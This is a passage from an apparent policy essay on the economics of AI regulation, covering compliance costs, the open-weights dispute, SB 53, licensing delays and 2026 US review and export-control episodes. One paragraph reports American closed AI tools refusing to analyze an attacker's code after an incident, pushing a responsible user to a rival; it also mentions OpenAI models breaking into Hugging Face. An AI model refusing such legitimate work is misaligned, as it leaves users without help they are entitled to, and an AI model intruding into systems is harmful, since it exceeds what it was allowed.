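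Techdirt (2026), a technology policy blog, applies the same criticism to mandatory testing, which it expects to become an expensive box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can manage. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites earlier research that compliance costs can reinforce concentration and that companies can capture their auditors. It also cites work showing that a supplier gains power over customers once switching becomes costly, which would make any barrier to new competitors more valuable to the supplier. But the paper notes that large companies often use "openness" to strengthen their position.

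Amodei responded in a post for Anthropic that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He conceded that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American developers from competition, and said it would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with weaker ones, such as those from start-ups and universities, exempt. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation.

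Techdirt considers the distillation proposal revealing because testing would catch a dangerous model no matter how its developer made it. This holds only if the developer submits to testing. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective. Until it is, limits on distillation could slow developers who aren't tested, but they would also protect Anthropic's sales.

The letter's supporters have interests too. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* notes that Nvidia sells chips to everyone and that Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face build open models, so all of them gain if open models spread. The interests on both sides are a reason to check the numbers. A test that costs around €1 million would be a heavy burden for a university laboratory but a minor one for a company that has just spent hundreds of millions on training.

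### Whether careful developers gained

SB 53 mostly requires what the leading developers were already doing, so it cost them little, but it also barely reduced the cost advantage of rivals that spent less on safety. If a careful developer spends $50 million a year on safety and a careless one spends $10 million, a disclosure law that adds $1.5 million to the careless developer's costs closes less than 4% of the $40 million gap. The law helps the careful developer much more if it stops rivals from cutting their existing safety work, but several rivals weakened their safety promises anyway.

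In Ronnen's model, a careful firm earns less under a mild floor, because the floor improves its rival's product and buyers can see the improvement. Anthropic may have endorsed such a floor because it thought that customers cannot see safety, or that the floor was too weak to improve rivals' products much. It may also care about more than profit.

There is little evidence that customers, insurers or investors pay for safety. If they did, careful developers would need less help from the law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that the major developers are not obviously too poor to pay for the harm they cause, which would give insurers something to insure. But it also finds that companies are likely to spend too little on safety research, since much of the benefit goes to others, and that courts would probably not hold developers liable for some harms that arise when many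 AI agents interact. Insurers have no reason to raise a developer's premiums for harms the developer won't have to pay for.

Customers sometimes leave a developer because of its safeguards. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, American closed tools refused to analyze the attacker's code, so the Chinese company Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reviewed more than 17,000 actions instead, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. This single case is unusual, but it shows how a precaution can send even a responsible user to another developer. Anthropic's rapid growth shows that safety work is compatible with commercial success, but not that customers chose Anthropic because of that work.

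### Delay under a licensing regime

Under licensing, waiting for approval can cost a developer far more than the paperwork. If a new model would earn $100 million in its first year, a 30-day wait postpones about $8 million in sales and a 90-day wait about $25 million, compared with $1.5 million for compliance. Some customers may choose a rival in the meantime. An established developer can rely on revenue from its existing models while it waits, but a newcomer with one model and costs of $20 million a month would spend $60 million during a 90-day review before it earned anything.

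The United States came close to adopting a system of pre-release review in the summer of 2026. A leaked draft of an executive order provided for a voluntary 90-day review of powerful models. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the idea but acknowledged that participating developers would release their models later than others. They also doubted that the reviewing office had enough staff, since developers had recently released six models in three months. An office that could complete only one 30-day review at a time would finish three of those six in that period, and whoever set the order of reviews would influence which company reached customers first.

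President Trump signed a version with a voluntary 30-day review on 2 June, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off. The department lifted the order on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

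OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited about 12 days for permission to launch it widely. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that once the government has shown what it can do to a company that displeases it, a review is voluntary in name only.

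In this episode, the controls hurt two of the largest American developers. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 the day after Fable 5 was shut down and cited the shutdown as proof that American models were unreliable. Its shares rose 33%. The new model may explain much of that rise, but a license that binds only domestic companies can help foreign competitors as well as established domestic ones.

Smaller American developers may suffer more from the secrecy of the rules. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in August the White House went over its framework for vetting models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but refused to publish it. A company outside that group cannot design a model to pass a test it has never seen, or tell investors how long approval will take.
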